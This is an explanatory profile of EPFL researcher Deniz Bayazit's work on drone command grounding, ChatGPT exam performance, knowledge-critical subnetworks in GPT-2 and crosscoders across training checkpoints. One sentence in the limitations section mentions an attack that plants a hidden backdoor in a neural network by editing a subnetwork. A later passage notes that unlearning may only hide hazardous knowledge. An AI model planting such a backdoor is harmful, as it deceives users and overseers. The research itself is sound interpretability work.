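# Deniz Bayazit: career and research on the inner workings of language models

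## Education, career and team research

Deniz Bayazit is a doctoral researcher in computer science at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. Bayazit works on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and particularly on interpretability, which is research that explains a neural network's behaviour by what happens inside it. Bayazit is first author of two interpretability papers. In *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models* (2024), Bayazit and four colleagues searched for the small part of a model that it needs to express particular facts. In *Crosscoding Through Time* (2026), Bayazit, Aaron Mueller and Antoine Bosselut tracked how a model's internal features change during training.

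Bayazit began a doctorate in September 2021 and was still working on it in late November 2026. In September 2026, EPFL's staff directory listed Bayazit as a doctoral assistant in the Natural Language Processing Lab, run by Bayazit's supervisor, Antoine Bosselut. EPFL's *Antoine Bosselut* page still listed Bayazit as a current PhD student in late November, when Silin Gao and Angelika Romanou were already listed as past students with the year 2026. The newest of Bayazit's papers on the lab's publication list is *Crosscoding Through Time*, from the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main conference of the field.

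Before Lausanne, Bayazit studied computer science at Brown University in Providence, Rhode Island, from September 2016 to May 2021, earning a bachelor's and a master's degree. From June 2018 Bayazit was a research assistant to Stefanie Tellex of the Humans to Robots (H2R) Laboratory and Ellie Pavlick of the LUNAR Laboratory, and wrote an honours thesis in 2020 with Tellex as adviser and Pavlick as second reader. That year the Computing Research Association gave Bayazit an honourable mention in its award for undergraduate researchers. Bayazit taught artificial intelligence and a course on language processing in humans and machines at Brown, then taught natural language processing for five semesters at EPFL, receiving a Teaching Assistant Award in spring 2023.

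In a 2025 CV, Bayazit lists three research interests: the mechanisms and behaviour of large language models, their training dynamics, and the factors that influence how they generalise and make decisions. Bayazit calls this "interpretability" on the personal page. In a 2024 CV, Bayazit also expressed a wish to help make AI systems more interpretable and robust.

Bosselut is a co-author of all the EPFL papers discussed below. The other recurring co-author is Negar Foroutan, who is listed near the front and finished a doctorate at EPFL in 2025 with Bosselut as co-director. Foroutan is second author of the paper on knowledge-critical subnetworks and had already published a search for subnetworks in multilingual models in 2022, so the group had worked on the idea before. Gail Weiss and Zeming Chen also worked on the subnetworks paper. Mueller, of Boston University, worked on the study of features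 during training.

### Robots that follow plain instructions

Bayazit's first publications are about how people who cannot program a robot can tell it what to do. Bayazit's honours thesis, *Generalizing Natural Language Instruction Following to Aerial Robots and Arbitrary Environments* (2020), addresses two ways that instructions vary. They depend on what the robot can do (unlike a wheeled robot, a drone can go up and down) and on the place, because every map has different landmarks. The thesis has a chapter on each, and each chapter is a paper that Bayazit wrote with others.

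Baichuan Huang, Bayazit, Daniel Ullman, Nakul Gopalan and Tellex published the first of these, *Flight, Camera, Action!*, at the robotics conference ICRA in 2019. Their users wore a mixed-reality headset, marked places in a room with virtual coloured boxes, and told a small drone aloud to fly there or take a photograph. Nine people tried it. On the first task, they needed about 18 seconds to give a command, compared with 27 through a web page and 9 through a version of the headset interface without free-form language. Bayazit reports that the language component was 94 to 95% accurate on test commands after the team had cleaned the data. On the raw commands, its accuracy was about 66% for goals and 85% for single movements.

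Virtual boxes work for a room, but outdoors nobody is going to tag every building in advance. Earlier systems also needed training commands for the specific map on which the robot would move. *Grounding Language to Landmarks in Arbitrary Outdoor Environments* (ICRA 2020), by Matthew Berg, Bayazit and colleagues, removed that requirement by separating the structure of a command, which is much the same everywhere, from the names in it, which a map can supply. Berg and Bayazit contributed equally to the paper.

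Take the command "Go to the medicine store". A neural network called CopyNet first rewrites it as a formula in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what has to be true over time. Here the formula is F(medicine store), where F stands for "finally": at some point, the drone must be at the medicine store. CopyNet can copy words straight from its input, so it doesn't matter if "medicine store" never came up in training. It only has to learn the frame around the phrase. The team trained it on 668 commands from an earlier project, with the names of landmarks on Brown's campus swapped in, and allowed three frames:

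- F(φ): go to φ.
- F(φ ∧ F(ψ)): go to φ, and afterwards to ψ.
- F(φ ∧ ¬ψ): go to φ but avoid ψ.

(On the textbook reading, the formula for avoidance is weaker than the English. It asks for one moment at which the drone is at φ and not at ψ, and a route straight across ψ could satisfy it. "Not ψ until φ", which the notation can also express, would be closer.)

The formula still contains the user's own words, and no map has a place called "medicine store". So the next component compares the phrase with the entries in OpenStreetMap, a free map whose contributors tag places with names, addresses and descriptions such as the kind of shop. It turns both the phrase and the tags into word vectors, which are lists of numbers arranged so that words with similar meanings get similar lists, and averages the vectors where there are several words. Then it computes the cosine distance between the phrase's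 vector u and each candidate's vector v,

d(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

and picks the landmark with the smallest distance. In the team's example the American pharmacy chain CVS comes first and a medical research lab second. People mix names and descriptions ("CVS pharmacy"), so the component tries every combination of the tags.

The system then looks up the coordinates of CVS, divides the free space on the map into irregular cells, and passes the cells and the formula to a planner, which returns a series of latitude and longitude points. The drone's own software flies the route. The irregular cells replaced a regular grid. In a small comparison over three runs, they cut the time needed to plan a route between two landmarks 48 metres apart from 90 seconds to 37.

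To test the whole system, the team asked 14 student volunteers to speak three commands each to a simulated drone over Tulsa, Oklahoma, a city not used in training. The drone did what they wanted for 32 of the 42 commands (76.19%). Each component passes a readable result to the next, so the team could trace the ten failures. CopyNet produced a bad formula in five cases, speech recognition failed in two, a planner bug (since fixed) caused two, and the system chose the wrong landmark in one. In *Following Commands in Cities*, the H2R Lab also reports flying a real drone outdoors, but only as an unscored demonstration.

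The language component did much worse in a second test. The team showed crowd workers paths drawn on maps and asked them to write commands that would produce those paths, collecting 1,540 commands for 22 urban areas. CopyNet found the right formula for 45.91% of them on average, ranging from 17% in one part of Jacksonville to 70% in one part of Columbus. Berg and colleagues suspect that unclear instructions to the workers explain some of the errors. Even so, this test seems the better guide to how well the system handles strangers' phrasing, since the 76% result came from 42 commands and a single map.

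CopyNet often failed on spatial language. Given "go to A near B", it tended to copy too few words. The next paper, *Spatial Language Understanding for Object Search in Partially Observed City-scale Environments* (Zheng, Bayazit and colleagues, 2020), also dealt with spatial language. In it, a robot used a person's description of an object's location to help search for the object in a city that it could see only in part. Earlier work had mostly treated spatial phrases as goals for a robot with full knowledge of its surroundings. Kaiyu Zheng led the paper, which appeared at the RO-MAN conference in 2021. By then, Bayazit was moving to Lausanne.

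### Team papers at EPFL

Bayazit's first EPFL publication, *PeaCoK* (Gao, Borges and colleagues, 2023), is about characters in stories and conversations. It presents a collection of about 100,000 facts about what different kinds of people tend to be like, for instance that a singer is good at singing and may have gone to a conservatoire. The team drew the facts from existing collections and language models, had people validate them, and found that they helped other systems write more consistent and engaging narratives. Bayazit is fourth of eight authors, and the paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL 2023.

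MEDITRON-70B, also from 2023, is a large language model for medicine. Zeming Chen led the work, and Bayazit is fifteenth of the twenty authors that EPFL NLP lists, so it is weak evidence of Bayazit's own research direction. Bayazit also co-authored a longer paper on the MEDITRON models in 2024.

Bayazit had a much larger part in *Could ChatGPT get an engineering degree?* (Borges, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024), a study of whether ChatGPT could pass a degree at EPFL, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Bayazit was one of four equal first authors, with Beatriz Borges, Foroutan and Anna Sotnikova. The other authors were twenty named people and two groups of EPFL staff and students who supplied questions or graded answers. Many people had already tested chatbots on exam questions, but this team wanted to know what the scores would mean for whole degree programmes.

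The team collected 5,579 questions from real exams, assignments and exercise sessions in 50 EPFL science and engineering courses. About 70% were in English and the rest in French; 62% were multiple choice and 38% required a written answer. The courses came from nine programmes and made up between a third and two thirds of the required courses in each. The team left out project work, which is an important part of an engineering degree.

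The team put each question to GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, and to GPT-4, which many people considered the best public model in November 2023. They worded each request in eight ways that a student with little practice could use, such as simply asking the question or telling the model to reason step by step before answering. They then combined the eight answers in two ways. A majority vote takes the most common answer and represents a student who knows nothing about the subject. The "maximum" counts a question as solved if any of the eight answers is right, and represents a student who can recognise a correct answer but not produce one.

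The team had GPT-4 grade the written responses, assigning each answer one of four marks worth 1, 0.66, 0.33 or 0 points. Because a model may not grade its own work reliably, teaching staff who had designed the questions also graded a sample by hand. In the preprint, Borges and colleagues report that GPT-4's grades were about 2.75% higher than the human ones on average, too small a difference to change the overall findings.

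| Share of questions answered correctly | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain question | – | 55.9% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | – | 65.1% |
| Majority vote over eight answers | 52.2% | 65.8% |
| At least one of eight answers correct | – | 85.1% |

Almost all of the gain over the plain question came from asking for step-by-step reasoning; the vote added less than a point. The 85.1% is best read as an upper limit, because eight attempts at a multiple-choice question will sometimes include the right option by luck, and a real student would not always spot it.

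At a pass mark of 50%, GPT-4 with majority voting passed 89% of the courses on their multiple-choice questions and 77% on their written ones, while GPT-3.5 passed 70% and 50%. At a pass mark of 70%, GPT-4 passed 38% of the courses on multiple choice. In each programme, GPT-4 passed between 80% and 100% of the sampled courses at the 50% mark. (Borges and colleagues give 83% as the lowest figure in the text of the paper, but their table lists first-year engineering at 80%.) GPT-4 did well on code and prose and worse on mathematical derivations.

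Making exams harder seemed to be only a partial remedy. GPT-4's accuracy in bachelor's courses dropped by 38% from questions that instructors rated "very easy" to those rated "very hard", but students also tend to do worse on the questions that GPT-4 gets wrong. The team called for universities to rethink assessment across whole programmes, and predicted that the problem would grow as models improved. Both models are long out of date, so the scores only show what students could get from a chatbot in 2023.

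### The turn to interpretability

In the exam study, the team examined only the models' answers, which showed that GPT-4 struggles with derivations but not why. With the drone, researchers could trace a failure to one component because people had designed the components and each produced something a person could read. A large language model's internal parts develop during training rather than being designed by people, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each part does.

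Bayazit took up that work at EPFL, where it overlapped with other projects. The *Deniz Bayazit* page on dblp lists the first version of the subnetworks paper under 2023, the same year as PeaCoK and MEDITRON-70B and a year before the exam study. Bayazit gives no reason for changing topics on the CV or the personal page.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives a probability to every token that might come next. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris".

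A language model produces its output through a long calculation that uses two kinds of numbers, parameters and activations. Parameters, also called weights, are adjusted during training and then stay the same whatever the model reads. (The "70B" in MEDITRON-70B refers to its 70 billion parameters.) The model computes activations afresh for each text, so a sentence about France and a sentence about Peru produce different ones. Researchers can look for what a model knows in either the parameters or the activations, using quite different methods for each.

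Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The model repeatedly predicts the next token in a large body of text, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the correct token slightly more probable. The model learns facts and grammar because they help with prediction, without anyone programming them in. Developers often save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, which are conveniently labeled by the number of tokens the model had seen by then. Researchers need checkpoints to tell when the model learned something, because they can't tell from the finished model alone.

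Ablation means removing part of a model, or setting it to zero, to see what changes. If a model without some part can no longer name Paris as the capital of France, but still writes normal English and names the capital of Peru, then that part mattered for this fact in particular. The checks on English and Peru are essential because enough random damage will make any model fail at everything. Bayazit uses ablation in both first-author papers, on the parameters of finished models in the subnetworks paper and on features in the activations of successive checkpoints in the work with Mueller and Bosselut.

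## Finding the parameters a model needs to express particular facts

A language model that completes "A cafe is a" with "restaurant" gets that word from its parameters, and even GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI, has 117 million of them. In *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023) looked for the few parameters that matter for a chosen set of facts. They call these parameters a knowledge-critical subnetwork. Without them, the model is worse at expressing the chosen facts but does everything else about as well as before. They published the final version at EMNLP, a large conference on language processing, in November 2024.

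Other researchers had already located facts in models, mostly to change them. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, knowledge editing often starts with causal tracing, in which researchers alter a model's activations and check whether its answer changes. This method usually identifies whole blocks of a model. Bayazit and colleagues instead searched for individual weights, and they didn't try to replace the old fact with a new one.

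### Scoring a fact

The team writes each fact as a triplet of two things and the relation between them, such as (cafe, IsA, restaurant). A template turns the triplet into a sentence, "A cafe is a restaurant". The team then removes the last word and has the model predict it from the rest of the sentence.

If "restaurant" gets probability p, the model's perplexity on this fact is 1/p. A probability of 1% means a perplexity of 100, and 0.1% means 1,000. For a group of n facts, the formula is

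PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability of the correct last word of fact i. The team used only facts whose last word is a single token. They also tried several templates for each fact ("is a type of", "is a kind of") and kept the one with the lowest perplexity, so that they were suppressing something the model could express reasonably well.

Removing the right subnetwork should sharply increase the perplexity of "restaurant". The model should still complete "A crate is a kind of" with "box" and predict ordinary prose as well as before.

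### Learning which weights to remove

The model is a function f(x, θ), where x is the text and θ is all the weights. A mask m has one entry per weight, 1 if the weight belongs to the subnetwork and 0 if it doesn't. The subnetwork is f(x, m ⊙ θ), where ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The opposite mask, m̃ = 1 − m, removes the subnetwork and gives the remaining model, f(x, m̃ ⊙ θ).

There are far too many possible masks to try them all, so the team learned the mask by gradient descent, the same procedure that trains the model, while leaving θ alone. Gradient descent needs to know how a small change in a number would affect the result, and a switch between 0 and 1 doesn't allow small changes. So each weight gets an adjustable number lᵢ, from which the program computes a score between 0 and 1:

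sᵢ = σ((lᵢ − log(log U₁ / log U₂)) / τ).

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. U₁ and U₂ are fresh random numbers that add noise, and τ sets how sharply the score moves towards 0 or 1. A weight joins the subnetwork if its score is above 0.5. The model runs with the score rounded to 0 or 1, but training calculates its adjustments from the unrounded score.

The mask is trained on a loss, a number that gradient descent tries to make small:

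L = λ₁ L_suppress + λ₂ L_maintain-KG + λ₃ L_maintain-LM + λ₄ L_sparsity.

Three of the four terms use the Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL(P ‖ Q), which is zero when the distributions P and Q are the same and grows as Q departs from P.

- L_suppress = D_KL(U ‖ f(x, m̃ ⊙ θ)), calculated on the target facts. U gives every token the same probability, so after "A cafe is a" this term pushes the remaining model towards having no idea what comes next.
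- L_maintain-KG = D_KL(f(x, θ) ‖ f(x, m̃ ⊙ θ)), calculated on other facts (KG stands for "knowledge graph"). It pushes the remaining model to predict what the original model predicted.
- L_maintain-LM is the same formula calculated on Wikipedia text, to protect general language.
- L_sparsity = (1/|θ|) Σ σ(lᵢ), roughly the share of weights in the subnetwork. It keeps the subnetwork small.

The team set λ₁ to 1.5 and λ₂ and λ₃ to 1, and raised λ₄ from 2 to 3 in the second half of training. To check that the terms did their jobs, they left them out one at a time on GPT-2 small:

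| Change in perplexity after removal | Target facts | Other facts | Wikipedia text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All four terms | +378.1 | +1.6 | +0.5 |
| Without suppression | −7.2 | −3.2 | +0.2 |
| Without the term for other facts | +21,141.1 | +1,697.5 | +0.2 |
| Without the term for general language | +259.8 | +9.0 | +25.9 |

The third row shows why the maintenance terms are necessary. An easy way to stop a model from expressing that a cafe is a restaurant is to break its handling of every sentence of the form "An X is a Y". A model damaged this way still handles Wikipedia text normally, so checking only ordinary prose would not have revealed the problem.

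The team also searched for a small subnetwork that could express the target facts by itself. Removing this subnetwork raised perplexity by 154.0 on the target facts and by 83.5 on other facts. Weights that are enough to express a fact may therefore have much more general functions in the full model.

### Results on GPT-2

The target facts came from WordNet, a database of English words and their meanings, and ConceptNet, a collection of everyday knowledge. The team started from a concept such as "location", followed links in the database for up to three steps, and collected the facts along the way. This gave seven groups of 11 to 19 facts from WordNet and three groups of 36 to 40 from ConceptNet. The control facts shared no entities with any target group. The team measured damage on control facts and text that it had not used to train the masks.

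They masked only the upper half of each model's layers, because earlier studies had found that lower layers handle basic features of language. As a baseline they removed the same number of weights at random from each part of the model. The results for GPT-2 small on the WordNet groups, averaged over three runs per group, were:

| | Target facts | Control facts | Wikipedia text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
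| Perplexity before removal | 162.4 | 73.2 | 37.7 |
| Critical weights (1.4%) | +590.9 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Random weights (1.4%) | +24.3 | +14.6 | +2.2 |
| Critical neurons (4.7%) | +715.9 | +22.2 | +4.1 |
| Random neurons (4.7%) | +23.8 | +8.3 | +8.3 |

The method clearly worked for individual weights. Removing the critical 1.4% harmed the model's ability to express the target facts far more than random removal did, and harmed everything else less. Results for the ConceptNet groups were similar, with a change of +636.4 on the target facts, compared with +21.0 for random removal.

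The effect varied widely between groups, though, with perplexity increases ranging from 62.3 ("building") to 2,216.9 ("magnitude") around the average of 590.9. The starting perplexity of 162.4 also means that GPT-2 small initially gave the correct word a probability of only about 0.6%. Removal cut that to roughly a third on average, and the correct word dropped from about 45th place among the model's guesses to about 366th. The subnetworks are also small only relative to the model. The upper half of GPT-2 small has about 42 million maskable weights, so a subnetwork with 1.4% of them contains around 600,000 weights for a dozen or so facts.

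The team repeated the experiment on larger versions of GPT-2 with three of the WordNet groups. Removing the critical subnetwork raised perplexity on the target facts by 256 in GPT-2 medium (345 million parameters), 5,780 in GPT-2 large (774 million) and 536 in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion), compared with 32, 7 and 2 for random removal. I wouldn't read a trend into these numbers, since the GPT-2 large average includes one run with a rise of 23,685, and one run on GPT-2 medium suppressed nothing. Removing the critical subnetwork also raised perplexity on control facts by about 3 in each model. In GPT-2 XL, random removal raised it by only 0.1, so removing the critical subnetwork no longer affected control facts less than random removal did.

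Because the mask is trained on one wording of each fact, it might suppress only that wording. The team therefore tested GPT-2 small on 20 other phrasings. Target perplexity rose by between 492 and 916 for the three groups tested, and control perplexity barely rose or fell. The suppression does generalise, as Bayazit and colleagues conclude, but more weakly than these increases suggest. GPT-2 small's perplexity on the new phrasings already averaged 3,231, so it rose by about a fifth, whereas on the original wording it more than tripled.

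### Do facts have a location?

The team ran the search three times on the same facts with different random seeds, and the resulting subnetworks had only 3 to 4% of their combined weights in common. If the fact about cafes were stored in one particular set of weights, every search should have found roughly that set. The overlap is still more than chance would produce, since three random sets of this size would share almost nothing. But subnetworks for three different groups of facts, found with the same seed, overlapped by about as much, so the overlap is poor evidence that the shared weights store a particular fact.

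Combining the three subnetworks for the same facts gave another clue:

| Weights removed from GPT-2 small | Target facts | Control facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One run's subnetwork | +379.1 | +0.7 |
| All weights found in any run | +1,984.4 | +44.9 |
| Only the weights found in all three runs | +7.9 | +3.7 |

Removing only the weights that all the runs agreed on hardly affects the facts. Removing every weight that any run found suppresses them about five times as much as removing one subnetwork, but it also damages some other knowledge. The natural explanation is that the model has several routes to "restaurant", and each search blocks some of them. Alternatively, the answer may depend on a great many small contributions, so that many different sets of removals can change it. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

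However, the subnetworks aren't arbitrary. If they were, removing a few more random weights might have restored the facts, but it didn't. The subnetworks are also densest in similar places, especially in the attention parts (which move information between words) of the first and last layers that the team masked. So there is some evidence that they are concentrated in a particular region of the model, but much less that they have an exact location.

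It's hard to judge how well a method locates a fact without knowing where the fact is stored. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that checking one localisation method against another only shows whether they agree. It also cites earlier work in which the success of editing and unlearning (making a model forget something) did not depend on targeting the parameters that localisation had picked out. *LACUNA*'s solution is to choose where a model will store some information before the model sees it, so that later methods can be tested against a known location.

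The parameters a model needs to express a fact may also depend on the question's format. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) adapted the masking method to four models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They learned a separate mask for each combination of a fact and a question format, such as open, fill-in-the-blank or multiple-choice. Each mask had to lower performance on its own combination while preserving performance on the same fact in other formats and on other facts in the same format.

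For facts about countries' official languages in one of the 7-billion-parameter models, removing the selected parts cut performance on the targeted combination by 29 to 89%, and on everything else by at most 8%. The masks for different formats barely overlapped, even when the team allowed overlap. Elhelo and colleagues also followed two models through training. In about half of the cases tested, a model that could already give a fact in one format couldn't yet give it in another format it had otherwise learned.

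This makes the weaker result on GPT-2's paraphrases less surprising, although rewording a sentence is a smaller change than switching to multiple choice. The experiment with random seeds looked at how many separate sets of parameters support the same fact in a single format. The study doesn't settle that question, and the team leaves it for future work.

### Weights and neurons

A neuron is a single unit in a layer, with many weights attached to it. When Bayazit and colleagues masked whole neurons, they damaged the target facts more than when they masked individual weights, but they also did more damage to everything else. On WordNet, control perplexity rose by 22.2, compared with 8.3 for random neurons. The team suggests that this may be due to superposition, in which models use the same neurons for several unrelated concepts. If so, removing a neuron for cafes would also remove whatever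 else it does.

*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) gives some support to the general idea. In tests of three unlearning methods, models with less entangled knowledge lost the targeted knowledge with less damage to the rest.

Several results from late 2026 suggest that neurons are more specialized than researchers had thought. In the October essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and says the number depends on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study of another Qwen model, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that most neurons have a single dominant role, though some mix concepts.

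In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

inneratom-ai (2026) does not accept the more optimistic picture. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* measured how many neurons a model needs for each token to keep its predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. This shows that each prediction involves many neurons, but not that any one of them serves several functions. inneratom-ai plans a separate test of the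 90% estimate.

None of this overturns the GPT-2 result. Qwen3-32B is more than 250 times as large as GPT-2 small. The methods also differ, since these studies examine what neurons respond to or contribute, while Bayazit and colleagues removed groups of neurons and measured the damage. A neuron can also have one clear function and still be useful for many facts. For example, removing a neuron that represents places to eat could affect facts about cafes, bistros and canteens. So the neuron masks could have damaged other knowledge even if superposition played little part.

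Larger models seem to offer better targets at this level. Elhelo and colleagues got their selective results by masking neurons and attention heads rather than individual weights. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for single neurons tied to a person, place or organisation in Qwen2.5-7B. Reversing such a neuron's activation selectively impaired recall for 131 of the 200 names they tested. Reversing the one for Barack Obama cut recall about him to 12% of its normal level, while recall about Donald Trump stayed near 100%. The effects were weaker in the other six models, and each neuron gives access to all the facts about a name rather than just one.

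### Suppressing a fact is not erasing it

The October 2023 abstract of *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models* describes the subnetworks as responsible for encoding specific knowledge. The 2024 abstract more cautiously describes them as subnetworks whose removal can suppress that knowledge. The experiments support the later wording. A higher perplexity shows that the model has become worse at producing "restaurant" after a certain prompt, which could happen even if most of the information were still in the model.

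The team tested this with CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five possible answers each. They identified the ConceptNet facts behind 363 of the test questions, removed the critical subnetwork for those facts from GPT-2 small, and then used three methods to fine-tune the model (train it further) to answer the questions. Head tuning trains only a new component that picks the answer. LoRA adds a small number of new trainable parameters throughout the model. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, including the ones the team had set to zero.

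| Accuracy on the 363 questions | Head tuning | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 37.19% | 48.67% | 42.79% |
| Change, random weights removed | −3.21 | −1.75 | +2.39 |
| Change, critical weights removed | −14.42 | −3.95 | −3.60 |
| Change, critical neurons removed | −6.61 | +1.28 | +1.47 |

Removing the critical weights caused an average drop of 7.3 percentage points, but most of that comes from head tuning, which left the model barely better than guessing. The drop was about 4 points, or 14 questions, with the other two methods. The model seems able to recover or relearn much of what it lost when training can change its inner layers. It recovered completely after the removal of critical neurons.

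Research on knowledge editing supports the same conclusion. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) studied ROME and MEMIT, popular methods that change weights in one or a few layers to rewrite a fact, for example so that a model says Marie Curie discovered krypton. The team trained a single mask on thousands of edits to GPT-2 XL. On ROME edits not used in training, removing the masked 10% of the edited layer's weights made the model prefer the original answer again in 82% of cases. One mask couldn't have put back thousands of different facts, so the originals must have survived the editing.

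The difference matters most for dangerous knowledge. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested methods meant to make models forget hazardous cybersecurity information and concluded that most appear to hide it rather than remove it. Elhelo and colleagues add that a method aimed at one question format may leave the fact available in other formats, or let the model recover it by reasoning step by step.

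### Limitations and misuse

Bayazit and colleagues tested only English, and only GPT-2 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. They didn't try other architectures, or models trained to fill in gaps rather than predict the next token. They also say a more thorough search over the training settings might find more precise subnetworks. A later study by Elhelo and colleagues partly addresses the limit on model size, though it uses a modified method and mostly well-known facts.

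In their ethics statement, Bayazit and colleagues suggest that the technique could help reduce bias in models. They also warn that removing a subnetwork could accidentally erase important factual or ethical knowledge, leaving a model that produces misinformation or offensive text. As an example of deliberate harm, they cite an existing attack that plants a hidden backdoor in a neural network by finding and editing a subnetwork. They advise caution with any model used for essential applications.

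## A method for tracking features across training checkpoints

The subnetworks paper studied facts in finished models. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, September 2025) studies grammar and when models learn it, and presents a way to follow individual parts of a model's internal representation through pretraining. The three revised the paper in April 2026, before the ACL meeting.

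A test score can show that a model has started to prefer "the octopi have" to "the octopi has", but not what changed inside the model. The model might have learned that the word "octopi" goes with "have", or it might have begun to recognise plural nouns in general. To tell which, researchers have to look at the activations.

The usual tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. At each token, one layer of Pythia-1B (an open model with a billion parameters) produces a list of 2,048 numbers, x. The autoencoder computes

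f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The list f has one number for each dictionary entry, and nearly all of them are zero for any given token. x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of x from f. Each column of W_dec is a feature, a direction in the activations that often matches a recognisable pattern in text, such as plural nouns. The autoencoder also learns W_enc, b_enc and b_dec.

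Features can be a more economical unit than neurons. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, found that fewer than 100 components accounted for most of a small Pythia model's performance on subject–verb agreement, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. (The comparison flatters features somewhat, because the 100 include "error" components that hold whatever the autoencoders failed to capture.)

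Features are hard to track by training a separate sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint and comparing the dictionaries. Entry 500 in one dictionary doesn't correspond to entry 500 in another, and matching entries by similarity is unreliable. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and text, changing only the random seed. With a dictionary of 131,000 features for part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. Two checkpoints would therefore seem to have quite different features even if the model hadn't changed.

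A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by learning one dictionary for all the checkpoints together. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea at Anthropic in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, and used it to compare layers of a model and to compare a model before and after fine-tuning. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues instead fine-tuned the original model's dictionary to see how its features change.

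Bayazit and colleagues applied crosscoders to pretraining, as did Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, which appeared in the same month. Ge and colleagues covered 32 checkpoints at once and mainly judged a feature's strength from the crosscoder's weights. Bayazit's team compared two or three checkpoints at a time and measured how much each feature mattered for a particular task.

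### Choosing the checkpoints

The task is subject–verb agreement. The model reads the start of a sentence, such as "The octopi", and the team compares the probabilities it assigns to a correct and a wrong next token, here "have" and "has". Harder examples put a distracting noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The granddaughters of every customer". The team used 3,577 English examples from the BLiMP benchmark for Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B, and two multilingual benchmarks, MultiBLiMP and CLAMS, for BLOOM-1B. All three models have about a billion parameters and publicly available checkpoints.

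For each model, the team plotted accuracy on the task against the number of training tokens. They also measured how similar the middle layer's activations were between every pair of checkpoints, and looked for points where either measure changed sharply. Pythia-1B's accuracy rose from about 50% (chance) to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, with a smaller turning point at 1 billion. OLMo's accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but its activations kept changing up to 3 trillion, which is a good reason not to rely on accuracy alone.

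| Model | Checkpoints chosen (training tokens) |
| --- | --- |
| Pythia-1B | 128M, 1B, 4B, 286B |
| OLMo-1B | 2B, 4B, 33B, 3T |
| BLOOM-1B | 550M, 6B, 55B, 341B |

Work by Ge and colleagues gives some independent support for the early Pythia checkpoints. They found that most features in a smaller Pythia model changed direction drastically around training step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens, which falls between the 1-billion- and 4-billion-token checkpoints.

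The gaps between checkpoints are large, though. Almost 99% of Pythia's training took place between 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, and the method can't show when in that period a feature appeared. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of checkpoints can influence the conclusions.

### Training the crosscoder

For a set of checkpoints C, let x_c be the activations that checkpoint c produces for a token. The crosscoder computes

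f = ReLU(Σ_c W_enc^c x_c + b_enc)

x̂_c = W_dec^c f + b_dec^c.

Each checkpoint has its own encoder W_enc^c and decoder W_dec^c, but all checkpoints share a single f, so feature 500, for example, activates on the same tokens for every checkpoint. Its contribution to each checkpoint's activations can still differ, because its decoder column may point in a different direction for each checkpoint and may be long for one and close to zero for another.

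Training minimises

L = Σ_c ‖x_c − x̂_c‖² + λ Σ_c Σ_i f_i ‖W_dec,i^c‖.

The first sum penalises errors in rebuilding the activations. The second is an L1 penalty, which for each active feature grows in proportion to its activation f_i and the length of its decoder column at each checkpoint. This keeps most features inactive most of the time. The factor λ sets the balance between the two sums, and the team raised it to 2 over the first 5% of training.

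Each dictionary had 16,384 features. The team trained each crosscoder on about 400 million tokens. For Pythia and OLMo, these came from the model's own pretraining data, and for BLOOM, from a similar mix of languages. Training on a pair of checkpoints took about 6 hours on a single A100 graphics processor with 80 GB of memory, and training on a triplet took about 12. The team expects that comparing many checkpoints of models with more than 7 billion parameters will be difficult.

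They used only the middle layer, the 8th of 16 in Pythia and OLMo and the 12th of 24 in BLOOM. They chose it because earlier work suggested that the first half of a model captures more abstract properties of language and is less tied to the next token. If a model moved some function from this layer to another during training, the feature could seem to vanish in the crosscoder's results.

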